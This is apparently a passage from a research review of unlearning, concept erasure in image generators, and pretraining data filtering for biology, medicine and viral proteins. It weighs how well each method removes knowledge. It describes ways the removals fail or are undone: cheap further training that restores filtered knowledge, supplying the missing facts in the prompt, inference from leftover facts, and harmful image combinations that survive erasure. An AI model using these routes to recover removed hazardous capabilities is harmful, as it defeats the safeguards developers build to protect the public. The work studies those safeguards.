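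DUMIC first looks for supporting paths, which are chains of facts that lead from the target fact's subject to its object. For the invented family, it would query the model about Mara, note the names in the answer, query it about those people, and continue until it reached Theo or the chain became too long. An answer contains only part of the information stored in the model, so DUMIC also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal representations into words and can reveal relevant names the answer left out. For every name it finds, DUMIC queries the model about whether a relation connects the two people, and it drops the name if there is none.

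A path that connects two people doesn't always imply the target fact. For example, Mara may be linked to Theo because her colleague plays tennis with him. DUMIC therefore uses another language model to check whether the facts on each path support the target without outside knowledge. It then uses multiple-choice questions to check that the original model has learned the facts on the remaining paths, and measures the model's confidence in each fact.

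The last step is to choose which facts to remove. This is a minimum cut problem, which is standard in network mathematics. Each link in a network has a weight, and the task is to remove links with the lowest possible total weight so that no route remains between two points. Here the points are people, the links are facts, and the weight of a fact is the model's confidence in it.

The invented family has three routes from Mara to Theo: facts 1 and 2, facts 3 and 4, and facts 1, 5 and 4. Suppose the model's confidence in facts 1 to 5 is 0.98, 0.90, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.85. The table shows every cut that has no unnecessary facts.

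| Facts removed | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.98 + 0.95 = 1.93 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.98 + 0.75 = 1.73 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.85 = 2.70 |

DUMIC would choose facts 2 and 4 and add them to the target. These are the same four choices as the minimal deep unlearning sets, because every inference in this family runs along a chain from Mara to Theo.

DUMIC uses a model's confidence in a fact as the cost of removing it, which protects the facts the model has learned best. This measure is convenient but questionable, because models often have the highest confidence in things everybody already knows. A rare fact held with low confidence may be more valuable to a user, but DUMIC would remove it first. A developer with a better estimate of each fact's value could use that instead without changing the rest of the method.

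### What the cut saves

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the seven *Harry Potter* books, which two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, had learned in their main training. They used other language models to extract 4,122 facts from the books as a reference. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as targets.

They compared three forget sets. The first contained only the 100 targets. The second added every supporting fact the search had found, for a total of 616 facts for Qwen and 639 for Gemma. The third, chosen by DUMIC, had 236 facts for Qwen and 232 for Gemma, so it added fewer than 1.4 supporting facts per target on average.

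To measure forgetting, they gave each supporting path a score of 1 if the unlearned model got any fact on it wrong. Otherwise the score was the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact on the path. They also tested the model on 30 facts near each target that didn't support it, and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table gives these results for gradient ascent and for NPO with an added term that protects a retain set. The last column is accuracy on a general reasoning test, which was 0.900 for Qwen and 0.814 for Gemma before unlearning.

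| Model and method | Facts removed | Paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | All support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | DUMIC | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Qwen, NPO | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| | All support | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| | DUMIC | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
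| | All support | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | DUMIC | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Gemma, NPO | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | All support | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| | DUMIC | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

DUMIC worked best on Qwen with NPO, where it weakened the paths nearly as much as removing all the support did and preserved far more of the nearby knowledge. With gradient ascent on the same model, it preserved much less. On Gemma, it avoided severe damage but left much of the support in place.

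The perfect score for gradient ascent on Gemma is a sign of failure. A model that gets everything wrong breaks every supporting path, and this one changed all its answers about nearby facts and solved none of the reasoning problems. But its score on a general knowledge test, in which it ranks ready-made answers, fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. This suggests that the model lost the ability to give answers more than the knowledge behind them, and it may still have held some of the facts it seemed to have forgotten.

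DUMIC's advantage over removing only the targets is also overstated, because its forget set was more than twice as large. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen with 236 training examples for each version. With NPO and a retain set, the targets-only score rose from 0.555 to 0.716, compared with 0.883 for DUMIC. Across five methods, DUMIC's remaining advantage was between 0.033 and 0.167, or roughly a quarter to two thirds of the original gain. Choosing the right facts clearly helps, but some of the original gain came from more training. DUMIC also preserved fewer nearby answers than the targets-only version in every case.

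In a further test on Qwen, Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which reduces compute by training only a small number of added parameters. With three of the five methods, removing only the targets made the model more confident of the supporting paths on balance, giving a score below zero. DUMIC improved the score for all five methods, but one was still slightly negative.

### Paths that nobody finds

A cut works only if it blocks every path, and DUMIC can block only the paths it has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, about half as many as the 2,794 in the reference, and found none for 7 percent of the targets. On Qwen, it found 2,618, compared with 3,197 in the reference. Coverage was worse without the Jacobian lens, especially on Gemma, where the search found no path for 24 percent of targets. Language models extracted the reference list from the books, so it probably has gaps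 too, and there is no way to tell how many paths are missing from both.

Performance also declined as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, DUMIC's average score across the five methods was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The weakest method fell to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search covered the additional targets less well. This trend is worrying for safety because a developer would want to remove far more than 200 facts from a field of science.

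Some inferences don't form a chain from subject to object. If a model retains the facts that one of four siblings was born in Oslo and that three specific siblings were born elsewhere, it can derive the fourth's birthplace by elimination. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of leak, includes elimination among six logical routes to a removed fact. The closure can handle such cases if someone has written a rule for them. If a developer leaves out a rule, the removal set will satisfy the definition but still leak the removed fact.

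The closure also covers only facts inside the model. If the developer removes facts 2 and 4, a user who knows that Ines's brother is Theo can say so in a question, and the model can combine that with the fact that Mara's child is Ines. Deep unlearning therefore protects best when the supporting facts are as hard to find as the target, and much less when they are in textbooks, as many of the facts behind a scientific result are.

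### Families and sciences

Family trees make good test material because every relationship is definite and researchers can compute what follows from it. The way models learned the facts in EDU-RELAT is less typical. The researchers added them in a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger suspected that such late additions are unusually easy to remove. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting was smoother when the model had an extra round of training on the facts first, while direct unlearning of facts from the main training was unstable. The *Harry Potter* experiments avoid this problem, but still consist mostly of relationships between characters.

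A model may also have learned together facts that a diagram shows as separate links. In experiments with an extended version of the family dataset, *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a fact was harder to remove when the training text had presented it in the same passage as facts the model should keep. Removal worked better when the model had learned a fact from several paraphrases. A minimum cut doesn't account for shared passages, because the weight of each fact doesn't depend on which other facts appeared in the same text. Scientific writing often puts a general principle, an ordinary use and a sensitive detail in one paragraph, so the facts in a minimum cut may be harder to remove than their weights suggest.

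A more basic difficulty is that dangerous know-how may not consist of facts of this kind. Baking bread is a harmless comparison. It involves some such facts, like the oven temperature or the proportion of water to flour in a particular recipe. But a person can bake bread in many ways, substituting one ingredient for another or baking longer in a cooler oven. "How to bake bread" is therefore an open-ended collection of targets rather than one target with one correct answer, and a developer who removed one recipe would have to consider all the others that would work.

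Know-how also involves judgement, such as recognizing when dough has risen enough or working out why a loaf came out flat. A baker weighs several signs, none of them decisive. Wei and colleagues' graded scores are closer to this than strict rules are, but each target is still a single statement about a named thing. There may be no single fact whose removal would stop someone from baking, as Barez and colleagues argued of capabilities in general, and losing any one fact may only make the bread a little worse.

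General principles create a further problem because they support so many conclusions. Removing the fact that Mara's husband is Oskar affects only what the model knows about one family, but removing the fact that yeast produces gas leaves it unable to explain brewing, some food spoilage or a good deal of school biology. A formal account could treat such a principle as a fact in K, which the developer can remove, or as a rule in R, which the definition treats as fixed. If it is a rule, the developer has to remove the particular facts it applies to, and there may be thousands of them. The 23 percent loss in the best EDU-RELAT result could be an underestimate for knowledge that rests on such principles and allows many substitutes.

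## Image models: harmless concepts that are harmful together

Few people would object to an image generator that can draw children and wine, but a developer may not want it to draw a child drinking wine. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) call this example "underage drinking" in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. With the invented family, the developer could name the fact to remove. Here the harm comes from how the picture combines permitted things, so someone who checked the child, the glass and the wine separately would find nothing to erase.

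Reassembly is also easier with images. Language models often fail to connect two facts, but an image generator only has to draw two familiar things in one picture, which people routinely ask it to do. A model trained without any pictures of a child drinking wine could probably still draw one.

If so, erasing the combination counts as suppression, not unlearning in the strict sense. Nie and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that a model that has unlearned "Superman" may still draw someone very like him by combining a man, blue tights and a red cape. They therefore aim to remove the model's ability to draw certain combinations, regardless of which pictures it learned that ability from.

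### Many combinations, one theme

Nie and colleagues call this task Concept Combination Erasing. A visual concept c is an object, an attribute or a style, and a combination is a conjunction of several concepts,

m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ,

which means that all of them appear together. A theme d is a label for what the whole picture shows, such as underage drinking. The task is to change the model's parameters so that it becomes much less likely to produce images of theme d, but draws everything else about as well as before.

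Developers need to erase a theme, which many combinations of concepts can express. A developer who erases "kids drink wine" still has to deal with "boys drink beer". Developers have lists of risky single concepts, but Nie and colleagues know of no established list of risky combinations, so someone has to find them.

Removing a harmful combination must also leave the model able to draw each harmless concept. A model draws a child drinking wine by combining its representations of children and wine, so training it not to draw the combination tends to make it worse at drawing either one.

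### How CoGFD works

Nie and colleagues propose CoGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling), which first searches for other ways to express the theme and then trains the image generator to stop drawing the concepts together.

For the search, a language model builds a "concept logic graph" with three kinds of link. Conjunction connects "kids drink wine" to its parts: kid, drink and wine. Equivalence connects it to a combination with the same meaning, such as "children consume wine". Inclusion connects it to cases under the same theme, such as "minor imbibes wine". One language model agent proposes the links and another checks them. The checker once rejected "youth drinks beverage", which would have covered a teenager with a glass of milk. The method then picks one of the new combinations and repeats the search from there.

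The training step relies on how diffusion models make pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it gradually. The early steps settle the overall structure and the late steps fill in the detail. CoGFD keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let D(p) be the difference between the noise that the two models predict in the early steps for the same text p. For a combination m with parts c₁ to cₖ, the training procedure minimizes

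L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ)).

The first term shrinks as the model's response to the combination moves away from the original. The second is smallest when the model's response to each part stays the same. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which gives most of the weight to protecting the parts. The exponentials add to this protection. The first term can't fall below zero, so moving the response to the combination further away soon barely reduces that term, while the second grows faster and faster as the responses to the parts change. The formula doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the combination.

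The method depends on restricting training to the early steps. Nie and colleagues measured the effect with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Before erasure, the average score was 33.1 for the combinations and 31.4 for their parts. Training on the first quarter of the steps reduced the combinations' score to 22.4 and the parts' score to 29.8. Training on the last quarter left the scores at 31.0 and 30.2, so it barely erased the combinations. The method also depends on the graph's conjunction links. Without them, it had no list of parts to protect, and the parts' score fell to 25.0.

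### What CoGFD erases and what it keeps

To test whether CoGFD covers a whole theme, Nie and colleagues built a dataset called HarmfulCmb, with 100 combinations for each of ten themes. A chatbot wrote the combinations, and people checked that Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures of the theme. The researchers gave each erasure method one combination per theme and tested the method on the other 99, with five pictures for each. People then judged whether each of the 495 pictures for a theme showed it. On all ten themes, CoGFD left fewer pictures that showed the theme than five earlier methods did.

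This comparison favours CoGFD, because it had everything in its graph while the other methods had only the one combination. It would be useful to test the other methods with the same list. GPT-4 built the graph and a version of ChatGPT wrote the test combinations, so the graph and the test combinations may share phrasing that human users would not use.

The evidence that the parts survive is stronger and comes from UnlearnCanvas, a public dataset that pairs 20 objects with 50 painting styles. Nie and colleagues erased 100 combinations, such as a cat in sketch style, continuing each erasure until a classifier recognized neither the object nor the style in the result. They then requested combinations that shared only the object or only the style with the erased one. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier still recognized the shared part.

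| Method | Same object, another style | Same style, another object |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| CA | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SalUn seems to have erased the sketched cat mainly by erasing sketches in general, and FMN mainly by erasing cats in general. CoGFD's lead over the better of these two in each column is smaller than the variation between runs, but only CoGFD did well in both columns. It also had little effect on ordinary pictures. The CLIP score on descriptions from a standard collection of everyday photographs fell from 30.9 to 30.7.

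### Cars without vehicles and wooden birds

Most erasure methods target single concepts, and tests with everyday objects show that the boundaries of an erased concept poorly match what a person would expect. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on Stable Diffusion with 79 objects in 11 categories. They described each object in 64 ways by adding a size, a colour and a material, as in "a small red wooden car".

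Erasing a general concept did little to its subtypes. After the researchers erased "vehicle", the models no longer drew anything for that word. But when the models were asked for "car", "bicycle" and similar subtypes, a classifier still found a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of the pictures, compared with 96 percent before. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80 percent for every erasure method. The lowest figures, for kitchen and indoor objects, were still 57 to 66 percent. As in the tiger argument, the models had lost little more than their response to the name. This isn't reassembly, however, because the developer erased only the general concept, even though they meant to remove its subtypes too.

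Erasing a specific concept caused the opposite problem. When the researchers erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. When they erased "red car", a red bus came out white. Recognition of the concepts that should have survived fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent, with the largest drops for those closest to the target.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found similar damage among objects that look alike. When they erased an object such as a cat, recognition of similar ones, such as tigers, fell from 85 percent to about 65 percent with four of the five methods they tried. The fifth, UCE, kept it at 83 percent, but models treated with UCE still drew the erased object 42 percent of the time, against 8 to 25 percent for the rest. Erasing a concept could also damage others merely associated with it, such as the moon when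 the sun was erased.

Erasing an object can also move its attributes to another object, creating a combination that nobody requested. After Saha and colleagues erased "bench", a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Stable Diffusion put the attribute on the wrong object in about 35 percent of pictures before any erasure, and in 52 to 61 percent afterwards. The model's attention maps, which show what part of a picture each word influences, suggest that the word "wooden" acted on the bird because the bench was gone.

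### Losing the ability to combine

Some erasure methods damage a model's general ability to combine concepts. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, then tested the models on unrelated requests such as "a green banana and a brown dog". Their main test scores pictures on whether they have the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and number of objects. The table shows some of the results.

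| Method | Nudity requests blocked (%) | Change in combination score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −10.5 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −16.6 |
| SalUn | 100.0 | −48.2 |
| EraseDiff | 100.0 | −83.7 |

EraseDiff's perfect score for removal means very little, because the model could hardly draw anything properly afterwards. Disabling all inference would protect Anna's year of birth in the same way. In a second test, the average score for drawing a single object fell by about 20 percent, while the score for drawing two objects together fell by 37 percent.

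Komaei Koma and colleagues describe the damage as "neither uniform nor inevitable", and ACE's results support this. ACE blocked nearly every unwanted picture without lowering the average score, but its score for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell by 31 percent, and it did 15 percent worse on the original requests with the nudity removed.

An unaltered model can also look safer than it is because it is bad at combining concepts. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten image generators on pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but harmful together. An early version of Stable Diffusion avoided the harmful result in 59 percent of its pictures, but in only 15 percent of those that showed both concepts. FLUX.1, a more capable model, nearly always drew both and avoided the harmful result less than 2 percent of the time. Better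 image generators produce these harmful combinations more often because they follow instructions more faithfully.

### Harmless companions of an erased concept

Erasing a concept can also remove harmless things that often appear alongside it. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models with Van Gogh's style erased often struggled to draw stars, which appear in some of his best-known paintings. Models with the tench, a freshwater fish, erased had trouble drawing fresh water.

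To measure this, Kim and colleagues introduced the CARE score, named after the initials of "co-occurring associated retained concepts". They choose one harmless companion w*, such as stars, and have the model generate S pictures of it. CLIP compares each picture xₛ with the word w* and with a set O of 80 unrelated object names. The score is the proportion of pictures for which w* is the best match:

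CARE = (1/S) · Σₛ 1[CLIP(xₛ, w*) ≥ CLIP(xₛ, w) for every w in O],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For stars, the original model scored 0.89. After the removal of Van Gogh's style, the score was 0.84 with UCE, 0.31 with a method called STEREO and 0.05 with MACE. General measures of picture quality can miss such a loss, because they average over thousands of unrelated pictures.

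Kim and colleagues also built a method, ReCARE, that collects words associated with pictures of the target, discards those too close to the target or irrelevant to it, and trains the model to preserve the rest. ReCARE scored 0.90 for stars. In the nudity test, where the companion was "person", it scored 0.94, compared with 0.97 for the original model and 0.11 for STEREO.

The scores agreed well with human judgements, but each covers only one companion, and a target may have dozens. The scores also depend on the model that does the matching. Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stayed consistent when they replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP. But in their figures, one method, AdvUnlearn, rose from 0.36 to 0.80, well above the original model's 0.47 on the same test.

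### Separating an object from a style

Combinations of an object and a style are easier to define than themes. For example, a developer might want a model that draws cats and draws in Van Gogh's style, but never draws a cat in that style. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Domain Manifold Unlearning (DMU), which removes an object in some styles but keeps it in others. DMU handles these combinations better than earlier methods.

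DMU keeps a running average, μ, of the model's internal representation of the object in the permitted styles. Training moves the representation f(x) of each permitted picture x towards this average and moves each forbidden one away from it. With both scaled to length 1, the loss is

- −μ · f(x) if the style is permitted,
- +μ · f(x) if the style is forbidden.

Ordinary training on all the permitted pictures continues at the same time, so that the model doesn't lose the styles or the other objects.

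With six forbidden styles, a classifier failed to recognize the object in 87 percent of pictures in those styles. It still recognized the object in 89 percent of pictures in the permitted styles, and recognized other objects in 86 percent. DMU's harmonic mean of these three figures, which is low if any one of them is low, was 87.3, and the next best method's was 69.7. When the requests arrived one after another, DMU scored 85.8 and the next best method 70.5. Some older methods did very badly in that test. For example, ESD removed every forbidden combination but left the object recognizable in only 12 percent of the permitted ones.

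DMU therefore improves the balance between removing a combination and keeping its parts, especially over a series of requests. Xiao and colleagues left CoGFD out of their comparison, so it isn't clear whether DMU is better. DMU also needs example pictures of both the permitted and the forbidden combinations, while CoGFD starts from a phrase and looks for related ones itself. The experiments covered one object at a time and did not test whether anyone could recover the erased combinations. This is a concern because erased celebrities returned easily after further training.

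Component-level erasure doesn't solve the problem of harmless concepts that are harmful together, because its components are parts of a single concept's representation. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) divides that representation into four parts, according to whether each part changes with the starting noise and whether it changes with the text. The method removes only the part that changes with the text but stays stable when the noise changes, on the assumption that this part carries most of the concept. Recognition of the erased object fell from 90.5 to 9.4 percent, while recognition of other objects fell only to 87.8 percent. This could help a developer erase wine without harming grape juice, but not one who wants to keep both wine and children and block only their combination.

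### Whether the list of themes has an end

On one reading of this evidence, developers can erase harmful combinations one theme at a time. CoGFD covered many versions of a theme from one example, and DMU handled up to 30 forbidden styles for an object with twice the usual training. The approach suits targets that someone can name in advance. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a model with "a mouse in Disney style" erased no longer drew a recognizable Mickey Mouse. A company wants to protect a limited number of characters and can describe what they look like.

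These drawbacks may add up, however. Five of HarmfulCmb's ten themes concern minors doing things they shouldn't, so each of those erasures affects how the model draws children. The published tests measure each theme separately, so they don't measure how well a model would draw a child after all five erasures. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the 63 described versions of a couch one by one worked better than erasing them all together, but that requires 63 rounds of erasure for one object with only three sizes, three colours and three materials.

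The other reading is that the list of themes has no end. The 79 objects in Saha and colleagues' test form 3,081 pairs and 79,079 groups of three. Nearly all are harmless, but somebody has to find the exceptions. CoGFD can search for different versions of a theme only after a person has thought of the theme. Whether a theme is harmful also depends on context. Two of those in HarmfulCmb pair Muslims with pork or alcohol, and such a picture could be an insult or an illustration for an article about religious rules. Zhang and colleagues call the set of harmful combinations open-ended, because a new meme or event can make a previously harmless pair offensive.

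The researchers' tests also suggest that current methods generalize only partly. On ten harmful combinations, unaltered Stable Diffusion avoided the harmful result in 23 percent of pictures. CoGFD raised this to 38 percent, and the best of the nine methods reached 45 percent but did more damage to other concepts. These figures may somewhat understate what the methods can do, because developers had tuned most of them for an older version of the model. In a separate test, the researchers trained two detectors to recognize harmful combinations in finished pictures. These found 91 and 85 percent of harmful pictures when they had trained on the same pairs of concepts, but only 68 and 70 percent when the pairs were new. Before this training they had found less than a quarter, so what they learned clearly extended beyond the pairs they trained on.

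The first reading seems right for a short list of named characters or styles, and the second for harmful pictures in general. Even a list of single concepts may be harder to complete than it looks, because some of those concepts can themselves be combinations. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) suggests that nudity is harder to pin down than an object or a style because it often emerges from several cues, such as posture and the amount of bare skin.

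## What happens when an ingredient is left out of training

When an erased fact or image comes back, developers often can't tell whether the model rebuilt it or never lost it. Filtering the training data removes much of this doubt. A model that was never trained on the material has no residual knowledge of it, so anything it produces on the subject must come from the permitted data, the user, or documents the filter missed. The strong claim that a capable model can rebuild whatever a developer removes already fails for telephone numbers. Filtered models are the cleanest test of whether it holds for a whole field of science.

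*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out what a complete filter guarantees. If D_H is the excluded material and Θ the parameters of the trained model, then

I(D_H; Θ) = 0.

This resembles Deeb and Roger's condition for perfect unlearning, applied to a body of text instead of a single answer. But the paper adds that permitted data can still support the harmful task, and the formula does not measure how much.

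### Biology without the sensitive part

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that had passed their biology filter. The filter checked more than 400 million documents against about 6,000 keywords and added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless on its own. Always choosing the longest of the four options is right 46 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. They therefore made two harder versions. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without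 showing it the options together.

On this last version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered the score further. Circuit breaking is a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text. Filtering hardly changed general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension, high-school and college biology, and 53 subjects outside biology.

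So these models kept much of their ordinary biology knowledge but did not rebuild the sensitive part from it, at least when they had to answer immediately. Their scores on the sensitive questions also did not change after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text. Unlearned models often fail this test, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same training. Harmless training brings back hidden knowledge, so these models apparently had none to recover.

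This is evidence against the strong claim, but it is weaker than it looks. Some of the questions ask what a particular experiment observed, which nobody can deduce from a textbook. A low score on them shows that the model lacks those details, not that it couldn't reason its way to a result that follows from general principles. The filter also removed more than the target, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Many supporting facts were probably lost, much as in deep unlearning.

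The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the standard questions correctly, and none of the models had the extra training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. A model that can barely use the sensitive material after training on it is unlikely to work it out without that training.

In one failed experiment, the researchers rewrote the sensitive documents to make their content false and added them to the training data, hoping to make the models more robustly ignorant. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice tests. The false documents couldn't have taught the models true biology, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. A rising score on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that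 a model has rebuilt the missing knowledge.

The effect was smaller at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to a random baseline, while the model kept its useful abilities. The remaining accuracy could have come from general science, documents the classifier missed or the format of the test, and a single score can't distinguish between these sources.

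### Medicine without medical text

A broader subject is a better test of inference because more of it follows from what a model is allowed to learn. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

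With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. The token-filtered model's answers to ordinary health questions were sometimes fluent but nearly always wrong; one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

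The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. It should have narrowed if large models could readily work out medicine from biology and everyday knowledge. Filtered models did get better at medical text as they got larger, but much more slowly than models trained on it.

Part of this gap comes from missing vocabulary. A model that was never trained on a drug's name will predict medical text badly even if it can explain how such a drug might work. The exam questions have a similar bias, since answering them requires knowing the names of diseases and treatments. The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how much of medical writing the model lost, and an unknown part of that loss is terminology that a user could supply.

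Any medical ability that survives is just as hard to interpret. The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and even small increases in this error made filtering noticeably less effective. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short phrases quoted in English text. Someone who thought the data contained no French would have thought the model had inferred it.

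The model trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. Rathi and Radford think it could recognize medical questions without medical knowledge because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't use this kind of recognition to permit one and refuse the other.

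### How much general protein knowledge carries over

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from words. They avoid the problem of vocabulary because every protein uses essentially the same small set of amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, without viral proteins.

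One of their tests measures how well a model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein correlates with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how much the correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

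The filtered models therefore gained 36 percent of the improvement on viral proteins without having seen any, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent. This is perhaps the closest thing in the literature to a measurement of how much permitted knowledge helps with a removed subject. The general rules of proteins evidently apply to viral ones to some extent, and the rest of the improvement has to come from viral data.

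Further training on permitted data improved the filtered models a little more. After Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest one on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins, and 33 percent on a separate set of tests. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a clear difference between the two remained.

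These gains come from general regularities, and much less transferred between particular groups. When the researchers left out only some viruses, performance fell mostly on the families they had removed. They conclude that the models relied on data from a family to predict it well. Filtering also hurt performance on viruses more in larger models, as it had in medicine.

The study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. Nobody yet knows how much a given loss of correlation reduces risk.

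### Knowing the parts without joining them

Nearly all these tests require an answer in one step, and language models are bad at combining facts in one step. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about invented people until the models could recall 97 percent of the facts. The models could recall a person's closest friend and that friend's birthday, but still failed to combine the two facts when asked for the birthday of the person's closest friend.

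After training on text that combined such facts about some people, the models could answer new kinds of combined question about those people, but never about people whose facts they had only seen separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a related pattern, in which models succeed if the second step looks like something from training and fail if it doesn't.

Filtering may work partly because it removes text that connects general science to a sensitive use. Without that text, a model may have all the components but be unable to combine them immediately. A model that reasons in written steps can overcome this, but the experiments on filtered models provide little evidence about that case. Rathi and Radford point out that a model that has to reason at length about a removed subject gives a monitoring system much more text to examine, though this helps only when the developer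 runs the model.

*Connecting the Dots* is still the best evidence that a model can infer information removed from its training data. Besides the unnamed city, it describes models that trained only on the results of single coin flips and could then state whether the coin was biased. Others trained only on pairs of numbers and could write down the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both models are now old.

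However, the models in these experiments saw about 5,000 measurements for each hidden city, all relevant and consistent with one another. Ordinary text would contain fewer clues to a removed fact, if any, and they would be mixed with unrelated material. The models also failed to learn some of the functions. So the experiments establish that models can infer removed facts from clues, while the filtering studies suggest that this ability contributed little in small models trained on ordinary data. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of the far more capable models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether the same is true of them. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, with very large models learning a subject from the few passages that the filter misses.

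### When somebody supplies what is missing

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This shows that they could read and use the information, but not that they could reason with it, because the questions were designed to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood both further training and a supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues also note that if a search tool can find the information, a person can usually find it without the model.

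The other way to supply missing material is to train the model on it. Many of the best-known results on filtering concern this case, and they are easy to mistake for results about whether a model can infer what was left out. A model that regains a subject by training on it is relearning, which shows how quickly it can be taught but not whether it could have worked the subject out.

By this measure, filtering works better than unlearning, but further training can still restore what it removed. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over ten times as much as methods applied after training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost less than $100 in computing. In their own experiments on viral proteins, further training restored nearly all the lost performance for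 under $80, even in the largest model.

Computing costs are therefore not much of an obstacle, but obtaining the data may be. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing the WMDP documents and questions, which are only a harmless substitute. By contrast, most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. How much a filter protects an open-weight model depends heavily on whether the missing data is expensive to produce or already public.

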